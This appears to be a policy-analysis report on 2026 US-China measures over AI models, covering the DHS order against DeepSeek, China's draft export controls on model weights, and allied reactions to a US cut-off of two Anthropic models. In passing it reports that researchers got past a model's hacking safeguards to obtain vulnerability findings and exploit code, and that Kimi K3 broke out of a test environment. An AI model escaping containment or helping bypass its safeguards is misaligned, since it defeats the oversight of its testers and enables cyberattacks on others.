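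The order bars the agencies from buying products from DeepSeek or its affiliates, and from using other companies' products that contain DeepSeek's models. It does not cover the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or national security systems. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek. Agencies can apply for exceptions, and DHS will review the order every year.

DHS gave several reasons for the order. DeepSeek's own service stores users' data in China, where the government has extensive access to private companies' systems. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that researchers had found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's iPhone app and that DHS warned the models might contain malware. The first two reasons do not apply to products that an American contractor runs on its own servers using downloaded weights. The order covers those products too,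 so the case for it depends partly on the less certain claim that the weights are dangerous.

MOFCOM replied on 20 October with "strong dissatisfaction and resolute opposition". It demanded that the United States revoke the measure and use the two countries' new dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Xinhua described the order, which named only DeepSeek, as covering AI products from Chinese companies generally. Other Chinese models remained acceptable to at least part of the US government. Reuters had reported in September that a government website had been using one from Alibaba to search proposed regulations.

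The ministry named no countermeasure. Financial Express notes that the ministry again made action conditional on substantial harm, which would be hard to demonstrate here. The Commerce Department, the Navy and several states had already banned DeepSeek from government devices, so the company probably had few government customers left to lose. Damage to its reputation with private buyers may have hurt it more, but nobody has measured that.

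### Which sanctions MOFCOM meant

In its statement of 20 October, MOFCOM also condemned American sanctions over the "theft of trade secrets". A month later Reuters reported that US officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action against Chinese AI companies". The two statements concern different companies, so they do not conflict.

The State Department had imposed the sanctions on 19 October, the day DHS published its order, on five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to trial evidence, Ding had copied more than two thousand pages of Google's confidential AI information between May 2022 and April 2023. He later founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. ABC News'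 *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

Besides Zhisuan, the State Department sanctioned MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may not invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). None of the five is among the six developers that the American agencies had accused of distillation.

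On the available evidence, Washington had not punished any major Chinese developer for distillation as of 20 November, nor had it carried out Bessent's July threat. Reuters' wording is too broad if taken literally, because Zhisuan was an AI company, though an obscure one, and the DeepSeek order restricts a leading developer. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had also been on the Entity List since January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military.

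On 26 October, a week after the sanctions, MOFCOM published draft rules on foreign theft of Chinese trade secrets. They would let the ministry investigate foreign companies and individuals, stop them from trading with China or investing there, and keep their staff out of the country. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, compares the draft with the American law of January 2023 that authorized the sanctions. The United States had used that law only once before, and never against Chinese entities. Both the law and the draft treat the theft of commercial secrets as a national security matter. The draft would also let MOFCOM act on a threatened infringement before it did any harm.

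Of Beijing's actions in this period, the draft is the most likely to have been a response to American accusations against China's AI industry, and it would be one that imitates the American law. The short interval suggests a connection, but ministries seldom write rules like these in a week, and China had already extended its trade-secret protections to data and algorithms in June. The sanctions may have affected when the draft was published more than the decision to write it. The draft was open for comment until 24 November, and it imposes nothing on foreign companies until MOFCOM adopts and uses it.

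### Chip controls and mineral exports

Beijing has answered chip controls much more forcefully than limits on its models. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its restrictions on chips, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. In September 2025 Washington widened its export blacklist to cover companies owned by those already on it. A month later Beijing imposed broad rare-earth controls, and both governments then shelved these measures under a truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

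Withholding advanced chips from China does it more harm than removing DeepSeek from official devices, because the removal takes away a few users, while the chip limits make it harder for every Chinese developer to train its next model.

A new chip rule on 16 November 2026 tested the truce. Chinese companies that cannot import the best American chips can rent time on them in foreign data centres. To prevent this, the US Commerce Department required a licence to ship such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, but exempted companies based in the United States. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

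MOFCOM used firmer language than it had over DeepSeek. In October it had promised to monitor developments and take "all necessary measures". This time it said China "will take countermeasures" if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It did not repeat the condition about substantial harm.

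On 24 November MOFCOM extended its suspension of the mineral bans until 27 January 2027, although Beijing could have carried out its threat by letting the suspension lapse on 27 November. Exporters still need licences for the minerals, and China still forbids exports to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund explains in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Earlier in November China had also extended, for two months, its suspension of the April 2025 export bans on 16 American entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes this extension to the two governments' trade talks.

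The previous suspension of the mineral bans lasted a year, so Beijing can reconsider much sooner this time. The truce itself runs until 10 January 2027. On 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20 per cent rate for China. MOFCOM called for dialogue and said it reserved the right to take "necessary measures". As of 26 November it had taken none in response to the tariffs or the chip rule.

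### Whether fear of Beijing restrained Washington

Most of the evidence that Washington held back comes from anonymous officials, and the best of it concerns the Entity List. In 2025 a committee of several US agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list. In June 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people, that the administration had held off adding them to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) gives the same account. China's foreign ministry responded by objecting to the Entity List, and Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay a positive signal.

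Officials had already decided that the companies posed a risk, so something other than doubt about that risk must have stopped the listings. Resistance from American suppliers is another possible explanation, since CXMT buys a good deal of equipment. It is a weaker explanation for why DeepSeek was not listed, because DeepSeek was not a large legal customer for advanced American chips.

Reuters reported on 20 November that the US Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) cites three people who said the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that could anger "industry or Beijing". The plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. It was unclear whether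 the idea had much support.

An outright ban would hurt American companies that rely on cheap Chinese models, and many had lobbied against one. The administration also dislikes regulating AI in general. Either reason would be enough to favour disclosure over a ban, so the plan is weak evidence that officials feared Beijing. The Chinese embassy gave a routine reply, opposing the politicisation of technology and promising to protect Chinese businesses.

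Trump's meetings with Xi are another place to look for restraint. The two met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Trump avoided a confrontation over AI at the first two meetings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Bessent had spent months pressing for tighter chip controls, but Trump's courtship of Xi and advisers who disliked a trade war slowed him down. Asked shortly before the Shenzhen meeting how hard to press Beijing, Trump said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

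The administration nevertheless issued the chip rule three days before that meeting. It had also published the DeepSeek order and sanctioned the Zhisuan group in October, less than a month after Xi's visit to Washington. DHS signed an order in July but published it only after the visit, possibly to avoid embarrassment, though no public evidence shows that this was the reason.

Fear of Beijing therefore probably delayed some measures and kept DeepSeek off the Entity List, at least for a time. It did not prevent measures that did China little harm or, in November, one that could do a lot. Officials disagreed among themselves, and the balance between them had changed by the time of the chip rule. The Republicans had lost the midterm elections, and a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had strengthened those who wanted tougher controls.

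American officials also had more reason to fear Chinese retaliation through mineral exports than through AI. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates cited in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times. The report says Chinese export controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. China can use this leverage to deter restrictions on its models even though it has few American models to ban.

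### Whether the truce explains Beijing's restraint

The trade truce gives Beijing a reason to avoid retaliation. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in a report published by NDTV that China should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team and hold off on new rare-earth controls, which would destroy the truce. She called Trump "Xi's best option." Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said China was showing "some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. He said China still had many options and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* points out that Xi also has reason to want calm because the Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027.

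The truce began in the autumn of 2025, so it cannot explain why China took no known costly measure over DeepSeek earlier that year. The first limits on DeepSeek came in January and February, when China and the United States were entering a trade war. China was clearly willing to retaliate at the time. In April, after Trump had announced worldwide tariffs, it restricted exports of seven rare earths and banned dual-use exports to the 16 American entities.

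The truce also did not prevent China from retaliating over other issues. While it was in force, China banned dual-use exports to ten American companies in June 2026 and announced its five countermeasures in August. It could presumably have responded to the DeepSeek order in a similar way without ending the truce. China more likely held back because limits on the official use of a Chinese model did too little harm to make retaliation worthwhile.

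The truce better explains Beijing's response to the November chip rule. Like the American extension of export controls in September 2025, the rule was meant to close routes by which Chinese companies could get around existing restrictions. China answered the September extension within weeks by restricting rare earths, but after the November rule it kept the mineral bans suspended. However, only ten days had passed by 26 November, and Beijing may be waiting for the truce to end, so it could still retaliate.

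China's progress with its own chips may also have made it less eager to retaliate. Export controls hardly featured at the Washington summit in September, and the American side said it had taken those concerning national security "off the table". Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, attributes China's calm to growing confidence in its own suppliers. The research company TrendForce expects foreign chipmakers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). China's calm fits the theory that a state with alternatives has less need to deter the next restriction, but it is harder to explain given China's reliance on rented American chips, which the November rule targeted.

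Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, and a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers convenes in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more tit-for-tat measures after that, with China falling back on rare-earth restrictions. Congress is also considering a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, which one analyst told CNA would probably be a "red line" for China. If Beijing lets the mineral bans return on 27 January, the chip rule and the new tariffs will be a better explanation than any US action on Chinese models.

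## China's proposed export controls on model weights

After protesting against limits on its models, China proposed limits of its own on 16 October 2026. A draft revision of its catalogue of controlled technologies, from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology, would require licences to send the weights of the strongest Chinese models abroad but would let most open releases continue.

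### What the draft covers

The catalogue bans exports of the technologies in its first part and restricts exports of those in its second, according to a translation of the current version by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The draft would add 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

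China's proposal would ban exports of AI technologies including tools that write malicious code and alter it to escape detection, and high-performance agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for defence and core government networks. It would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", a class of especially sensitive national data. Other technologies, ranging from chip design to the translation of ethnic minority languages, would need an export licence.

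For developers abroad, the most important entry on the licensing list concerns the core technology of large models. It covers weights, source code, architecture and methods for faster training. A model falls under it by meeting any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

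Each of these conditions is enough by itself for a model to be controlled, according to close readings of the draft's annex by ChinaTalk, by the law firm Akin in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), and by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Early news reports left some doubt about this. The Straits Times described the size threshold as applying to models trained on "important data", a broader class of sensitive information, whereas the Beijing firm treats training on important data as a separate ground for control. If a model had to meet all three conditions, the entry would cover no Chinese model released by October, because none is estimated to have used 10^26 operations.

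According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. For example, China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion at a time, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026).

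By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) of text. Suppose a model had 2.8 trillion parameters and used the same 6 per cent of them, or about 167 billion. To reach the threshold, its developer would have to train it on

10^26 / (6 × 167 billion) ≈ 100 trillion tokens.

A training run of 2 × 10^25 operations would cover only about 20 trillion tokens. A very large Chinese model can therefore fall far short of the computing threshold.

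The size threshold has more immediate effect. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models that exceed two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no models that large, though their next releases could be. A developer could avoid this condition by keeping a model just below two trillion parameters.

The ranking condition is much vaguer because the draft does not specify which rankings count, and rankings often disagree. Officials could consult public rankings from major Chinese and foreign testing organisations and industrial platforms. The measures include overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency. A small model could need a licence because it ranked tenth for efficiency, then stop needing one a few months later if better models pushed it out of the top ten.

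### Exemptions and automatic licences

Technology already in the public domain, through open release or academic publication, would be exempt. In answers to the press on 16 October, MOFCOM also said the controls on large models would not cover remote services. Foreigners could keep using a restricted model through an API, an app or a website, and companies could put lightweight versions on phones and other devices. Moving a restricted model onto computers abroad would count as an export, even if the Chinese developer still ran it.

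MOFCOM promised automatic licences for new open releases, with clearance almost as soon as the developer files. Published weights are exempt because a model is in the public domain once anyone can download it, but the first upload sends restricted technology abroad and would presumably need a licence. Akin notes that the ministries have not published all the details. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, also thinks it is unclear how immediate clearance would work in practice.

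The automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies. A developer whose model met the definition of a banned malicious-code tool could not get one, even if it planned to publish the model openly.

A model trained on important data would be exempt from that particular entry if the data are lawfully available to the public or make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, which would be 20 billion tokens out of 20 trillion. To qualify under the 0.1 per cent limit, the developer must also show that the data did not materially improve the model's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, take security precautions and prevent the model from reproducing the data.

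### What Moonshot would have to do

Moonshot published the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July, so the draft controls would not affect them. A successor of the same size would meet the size condition, regardless of its ranking or training method.

While the draft is pending, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies before making them, including transfers that had begun but not finished on 16 October. Authorising people abroad to use technology held in China also requires registration, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. Moonshot would file through MOFCOM's online platform. Filings must include the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

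These questions suit a sale better than a public upload, because Moonshot wouldn't know who received an upload or where. The form does ask about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. Moonshot would have to decide for itself whether the requirement applied, and registering would be the safer choice. Registration is not a licence, but it lets the ministries see who is exporting what before they settle the final rules.

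If the ministries adopted the draft unchanged, Moonshot's obligations would depend on how it delivered the model.

| How Moonshot offers the new model | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Foreign users reach it through an API, app or website | No export licence |
| It publishes the weights for anyone to download | A licence, with automatic approval promised |
| It runs the model on its own cloud abroad | A licence, for which automatic approval may be available |
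| It gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer or cloud company | An ordinary licence, unless another exception applies |
| Someone abroad copies weights that Moonshot has already published | No export licence |

Many customers would rather rent access to a model as large as K3 from a cloud company than run it themselves. A cloud company that wants to offer a new model on its release day usually needs the developer to transfer the weights privately in advance. Colville warns that the new requirements could delay or prevent such partnerships between developers and cloud companies for the most capable models.

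### After the consultation closed

The comment period closed on 15 November, but the ministries are not known to have published a final catalogue by the end of the month. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson still described the export controls as a proposal in mid-November. The interim registration requirement remains in force until the ministries finish the revision.

The last two revisions took much longer than six weeks. MOFCOM opened the previous one for comment on 2 January 2025, according to Xinhua's *China solicits public opinion on adjustment of tech export ban catalog* (2025), and issued the final version on 15 July. If the new catalogue takes as long, it would be issued in late April 2027. The revision before that was drafted in late 2022 and finalised on 21 December 2023, so the new one could also take about a year.

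Comments on a draft can change the final version. In 2023 the ministries narrowed or clarified some new entries on advanced technologies after hearing from industry, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun's *因时而变* (2024). But the final version of 2025 made the same number of additions, deletions and amendments as its draft. Neither precedent is a close guide to the current proposal, because ChinaTalk found no earlier draft that came with an interim registration system. Because that system already lets the ministries monitor exports, they could take longer to finalize the draft.

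A delay would also give laboratories a reason to publish large models early, because weights released before the new catalogue takes effect would be exempt. The size threshold will cover more models as developers build larger ones, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technology from the catalogue, but it has not said how quickly it would raise the threshold.

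### Why Beijing proposed the controls

The main explanations for the proposed controls are retaliation, imitation of American controls, fear of misuse, protection of trade secrets and a wish for bargaining leverage. Officials were discussing limits well before October. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, which summarises a Reuters report from early July, says MOFCOM had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. So the meetings began around early June, before Moonshot announced K3 and American officials threatened sanctions over distillation.

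The talks cannot have begun because of those sanctions threats or the American order against DeepSeek, which Washington published three days after the draft. The US directive of 12 June, which limited foreign access to two Anthropic models, could have prompted the talks or made them more urgent, but the reports do not show whether it came before the first meeting.

American chip controls predate the draft and could have contributed to it. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 presents the draft as a counterattack against them in *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, but the article cites no official statement to support this and includes MOFCOM's claim that the revision targets no country. That denial is weak evidence by itself, because Beijing had a trade truce to protect. The draft's content is better evidence against retaliation. The draft applies to every destination and still allows the two main ways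 Americans use Chinese models, downloading published weights and paying for remote access. Retaliation would also not explain the entries on solar cells and gene therapy.

There is clearer evidence of imitation. The 10^26-operation figure appeared in a 2023 US executive order, the January 2025 diffusion rule and a California law, and MOFCOM acknowledges that it drew on international practice. On 19 May 2025 the Chinese think tank CCID published a translation of the diffusion rule, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), hoping it would help Chinese government departments. Chinese officials therefore had a ready-made design, although the United States had announced that same month that it was withdrawing the rule.

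The Chinese draft copies only part of the American rule. The American rule controlled only closed weights, whereas the draft would also require licences for new open releases. It also adds the size and ranking conditions, which cover Chinese models that the American threshold would miss. It treats remote services in the opposite way to the American directive of June, which barred foreigners from using models running on American computers. Imitation explains a number in the draft and part of its legal structure, but not why Beijing wanted controls.

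MOFCOM says it fears misuse, warning that AI-written malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. Two incidents gave grounds for this concern. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. K3 had also broken out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by The News International, thinks Beijing will have to accept that some models will become dangerous.

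Fear of misuse explains the bans on malicious-code tools well, but not the treatment of large models. The draft is stricter about private sales to known customers than about open release. Officials worried mainly about misuse would be stricter about open release, because nobody can reverse it. Automatic licences might still let the ministries stop an alarming release, if "automatic" turns out to allow refusals.

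Protecting trade secrets explains more of the draft. Laboratories would still need licences to export the training code and other methods they keep private when they publish weights. Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that regulators were consulting companies in July on how to prevent Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technologies and leading start-ups.

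Chinese regulators may have had Meta's deal to buy Manus in mind when they drafted the rules. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy the Chinese start-up, which makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. The deal was reversed after Chinese authorities reviewed it. Under the interim rules, a company must register if a foreigner becomes the owner or controller of a listed technology held in China. In ChinaTalk's view, the final rules would bring such deals under export licensing, so a company could not escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving abroad.

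Concern about foreign acquisitions also explains parts of the draft that have nothing to do with AI. Biomedical companies could still license certain treatments to foreigners but could not sell the technology platforms behind them. A Hong Kong commentary on the news site HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), says China's solar companies had earlier exported technology and production lines that helped create competitors. This concern is harder to square with fast-tracking the release of model weights, which are some of China's most valuable AI technology. Beijing may have decided that the influence gained through open models outweighs that loss, and that the unpublished methods are worth more.

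Bargaining leverage is harder to test as an explanation, since a government can acquire it without planning to use it. ChinaTalk observes that in recent years the catalogue has mainly listed technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earth processing. HK01's commentary supports the draft as a source of bargaining chips to match American ones. Beijing can also reward countries that cooperate, since MOFCOM promises easier exports for shared projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

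So far, Beijing is not known to have offered to relax the draft in return for a US concession. Its leverage would be limited to future models, but officials could add pressure later by slowing the automatic licences, without writing a new rule. Columnist Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing has shown it can cut off the supply, even though it is not doing so now.

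The desire to protect valuable technology best explains the draft as a whole, and fear of misuse best explains the cyber bans. Part of the design came from American controls, which probably also made such rules seem more normal. Retaliation is the explanation with the least support. The version published in October was fairly mild compared with what officials had considered. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) describes the July options as ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

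### How Chinese laboratories adjusted

By mid-November several Chinese developers had made their models less useful to hackers. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4 before releasing it early that month and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August.

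Z.ai took its precautions two months before the draft, so the draft itself did not cause them. The July talks might have, because Z.ai was taking part in them. MOFCOM says it consulted leading companies before publishing the draft, so other companies probably had advance notice too. Tencent could have made late changes to Hy4 in the roughly three weeks between the draft and the model's release, but it could also have planned them months earlier.

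Alibaba's decision is even weaker evidence of government influence. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, notes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the company was already keeping its best model closed by April, apparently for commercial reasons. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai released strong models openly, which suggested that the government had not ordered laboratories to stop. Alibaba sells access to its best model, so it had a commercial reason to keep the weights from competitors both before MOFCOM's meetings began and in November.

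In July Webster suggested two signs of a change in government policy. The first was a closed-only release from a laboratory that had previously published its best model. Alibaba's November release does not qualify, because the company had already made that change in the spring. The second was an open model with limits that the government had required. Hy4 and K3.1 Pro come closer to this second sign, but there is no public evidence that the government ordered their limits.

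Commercial motives explain the cyber changes less well than they explain Alibaba's closed flagship. Removing a capability saves little money and may disappoint customers who use the models for legitimate security work, but it protects a company's reputation. American laboratories were also restricting dangerous cyber functions, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models were close to being able to do real harm. The proposed ban gave companies another reason to remove these capabilities, since they could not get an automatic licence for a banned tool. The draft most likely reinforced precautions that some laboratories already wanted to take.

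Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving offensive cyber material out of training is cost-effective but cannot remove all the risk.

Open releases have continued. In late November, the state-owned China Telecom was offering the weights of Xing4.1-Preview on Hugging Face. This suggests that officials have not turned against open weights in general. However, the model has 285 billion parameters, about a seventh of the proposed size threshold, so its release does not show how they would treat a much larger one.

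### Reactions abroad

Companies that depend on Chinese models reacted mainly with uncertainty. In India, Shivam warned that businesses using DeepSeek or Qwen might find it harder to plan for future releases, overseas hosting and commercial use. The controls would not affect the models they already run. An Indian company would have a problem only if it needed a new model that met one of the thresholds and the ministries delayed or refused the licence.

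American commentators disagreed about how much the draft would change. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the draft was "more than routine maintenance" and a sign that Beijing would keep protecting its strongest industries even as relations with the West improved. ChinaTalk stressed that openness had won Chinese companies trust and users worldwide, which gives Beijing a reason to limit the controls.

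Users outside China have few current alternatives. Webster estimated in July that Chinese laboratories supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. Thorbecke thinks a cut-off could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions more than China's own AI industry. Both are commentators' assessments, not government responses.

Some efforts that look like responses to the draft controls began before MOFCOM published them. Nvidia announced a coalition to build open models in March 2026 and an alliance for open AI security tools in July. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, so it had a commercial reason to support them whatever Beijing did.

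## How third countries hedged and formed alliances

Most countries do not make a leading AI model, so their governments must decide which foreign suppliers to rely on. In June 2026 the United States cut foreigners off from two of its most capable closed models for nearly three weeks. Politicians across Europe responded by calling for independence from American AI, but they announced very little that was new. Most of the spending, and the plans for the international groupings that now compete to attract these countries, date from before the cut-off.

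### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of approved organisations for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government letter that cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to deny two of its models to every foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone but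 kept its older models available. Companies that used the two models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, some in the middle of a task.

The reason for the order is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that finding is right, the order denied foreigners a capability that a Chinese company could still supply. However, Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. Officials may also have had other concerns. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos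 and might distil it.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used those powers to require a licence for every foreigner. The department had said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software did not count as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it regulate remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

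Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the United States had previously applied export controls to chips but never to an AI model. (The 2025 diffusion rule included controls on model weights, but they never took effect.) Allied governments learned that an official could withdraw an American AI service in an evening, without a new law or published criteria.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained restricted. The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at an exempted American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the exemption did not cover French power companies.

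The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. On 30 June, it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more of its partners, including international ones.

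Although the order concerned closed models, it gave foreign customers a new reason to want open weights, because no government can switch off copies they already hold. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, published a commentary arguing that the ban helped make open weights attractive. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects some countries to avoid American AI and probably turn to Chinese products. These are commentators' inferences rather than counts of customers who switched. A worried customer could also sign up with a second American provider, which would help if the next order named only one company but not if it covered the whole industry.

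### What allied governments said and did

President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the Group of Seven (G7) leaders in Evian from 15 to 17 June, gave the most prominent warning. He argued that Washington would harm itself by restricting Mythos, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). According to SecurityWeek, he pleaded forcefully for the technology to be shared and warned that the companies behind it could lose value.

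Macron also tried to negotiate. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive and led talks at the summit about access to the best models through "trusted partners". These partners, which could be countries or companies, would use American models to strengthen their cyber defences. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls the idea a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure.

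The G7 summit at Evian did not give anyone a right of access. In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials and cybersecurity experts to study how advanced AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Nine days later, the United States applied the phrase "trusted partners" to American organisations. The G7 Research Group, which tracks the summits' commitments, views the summit more favourably, judging its digital commitments few but substantial.

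Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that the episode showed again why Europe needed more control over its technology. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was more conciliatory at the summit. She praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and said it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models. Drezner's theory of sanctions roughly implies that allies will bargain for an exemption while complaining about dependence. It is unclear whether the bargaining worked, because Anthropic's new filter and the company's own talks with officials could explain the restoration without Macron's involvement.

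National politicians were blunter, but most held no office that would have let them act. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* collects the French reactions, many from party leaders preparing for the 2027 presidential election. Bruno Retailleau wanted to redirect public purchasing to sovereign suppliers, Jordan Bardella wanted faster support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon's party proposed using national savings to fund digital infrastructure. Gabriel Attal compared Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea passage for much of the world's oil.

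Benjamin Haddad, a serving minister, said Europe could not remain an open market dependent on technology that others controlled, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Dutch party leader Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back and that the Netherlands should speed up work on its own models. In Britain, former armed forces minister Al Carns said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying or testing the model.

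The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the letter, described the cut-off as a further step towards normalising such interruptions. The council, an advisory body, also observed that Washington's idea of digital sovereignty had come to resemble Beijing's, with the state asserting control over private developers.

None of these speeches or notes committed money or changed a law or purchasing rule. Governments had planned the large European programmes earlier.

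| Programme or proposal | What it commits | Link to the June cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| EU laws on cloud services, AI and chips | Proposals to build up domestic industries | The Commission presented the package in early June, before the letter |
| EU AI "gigafactories" | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, within a plan to mobilise €200 billion | Already announced |
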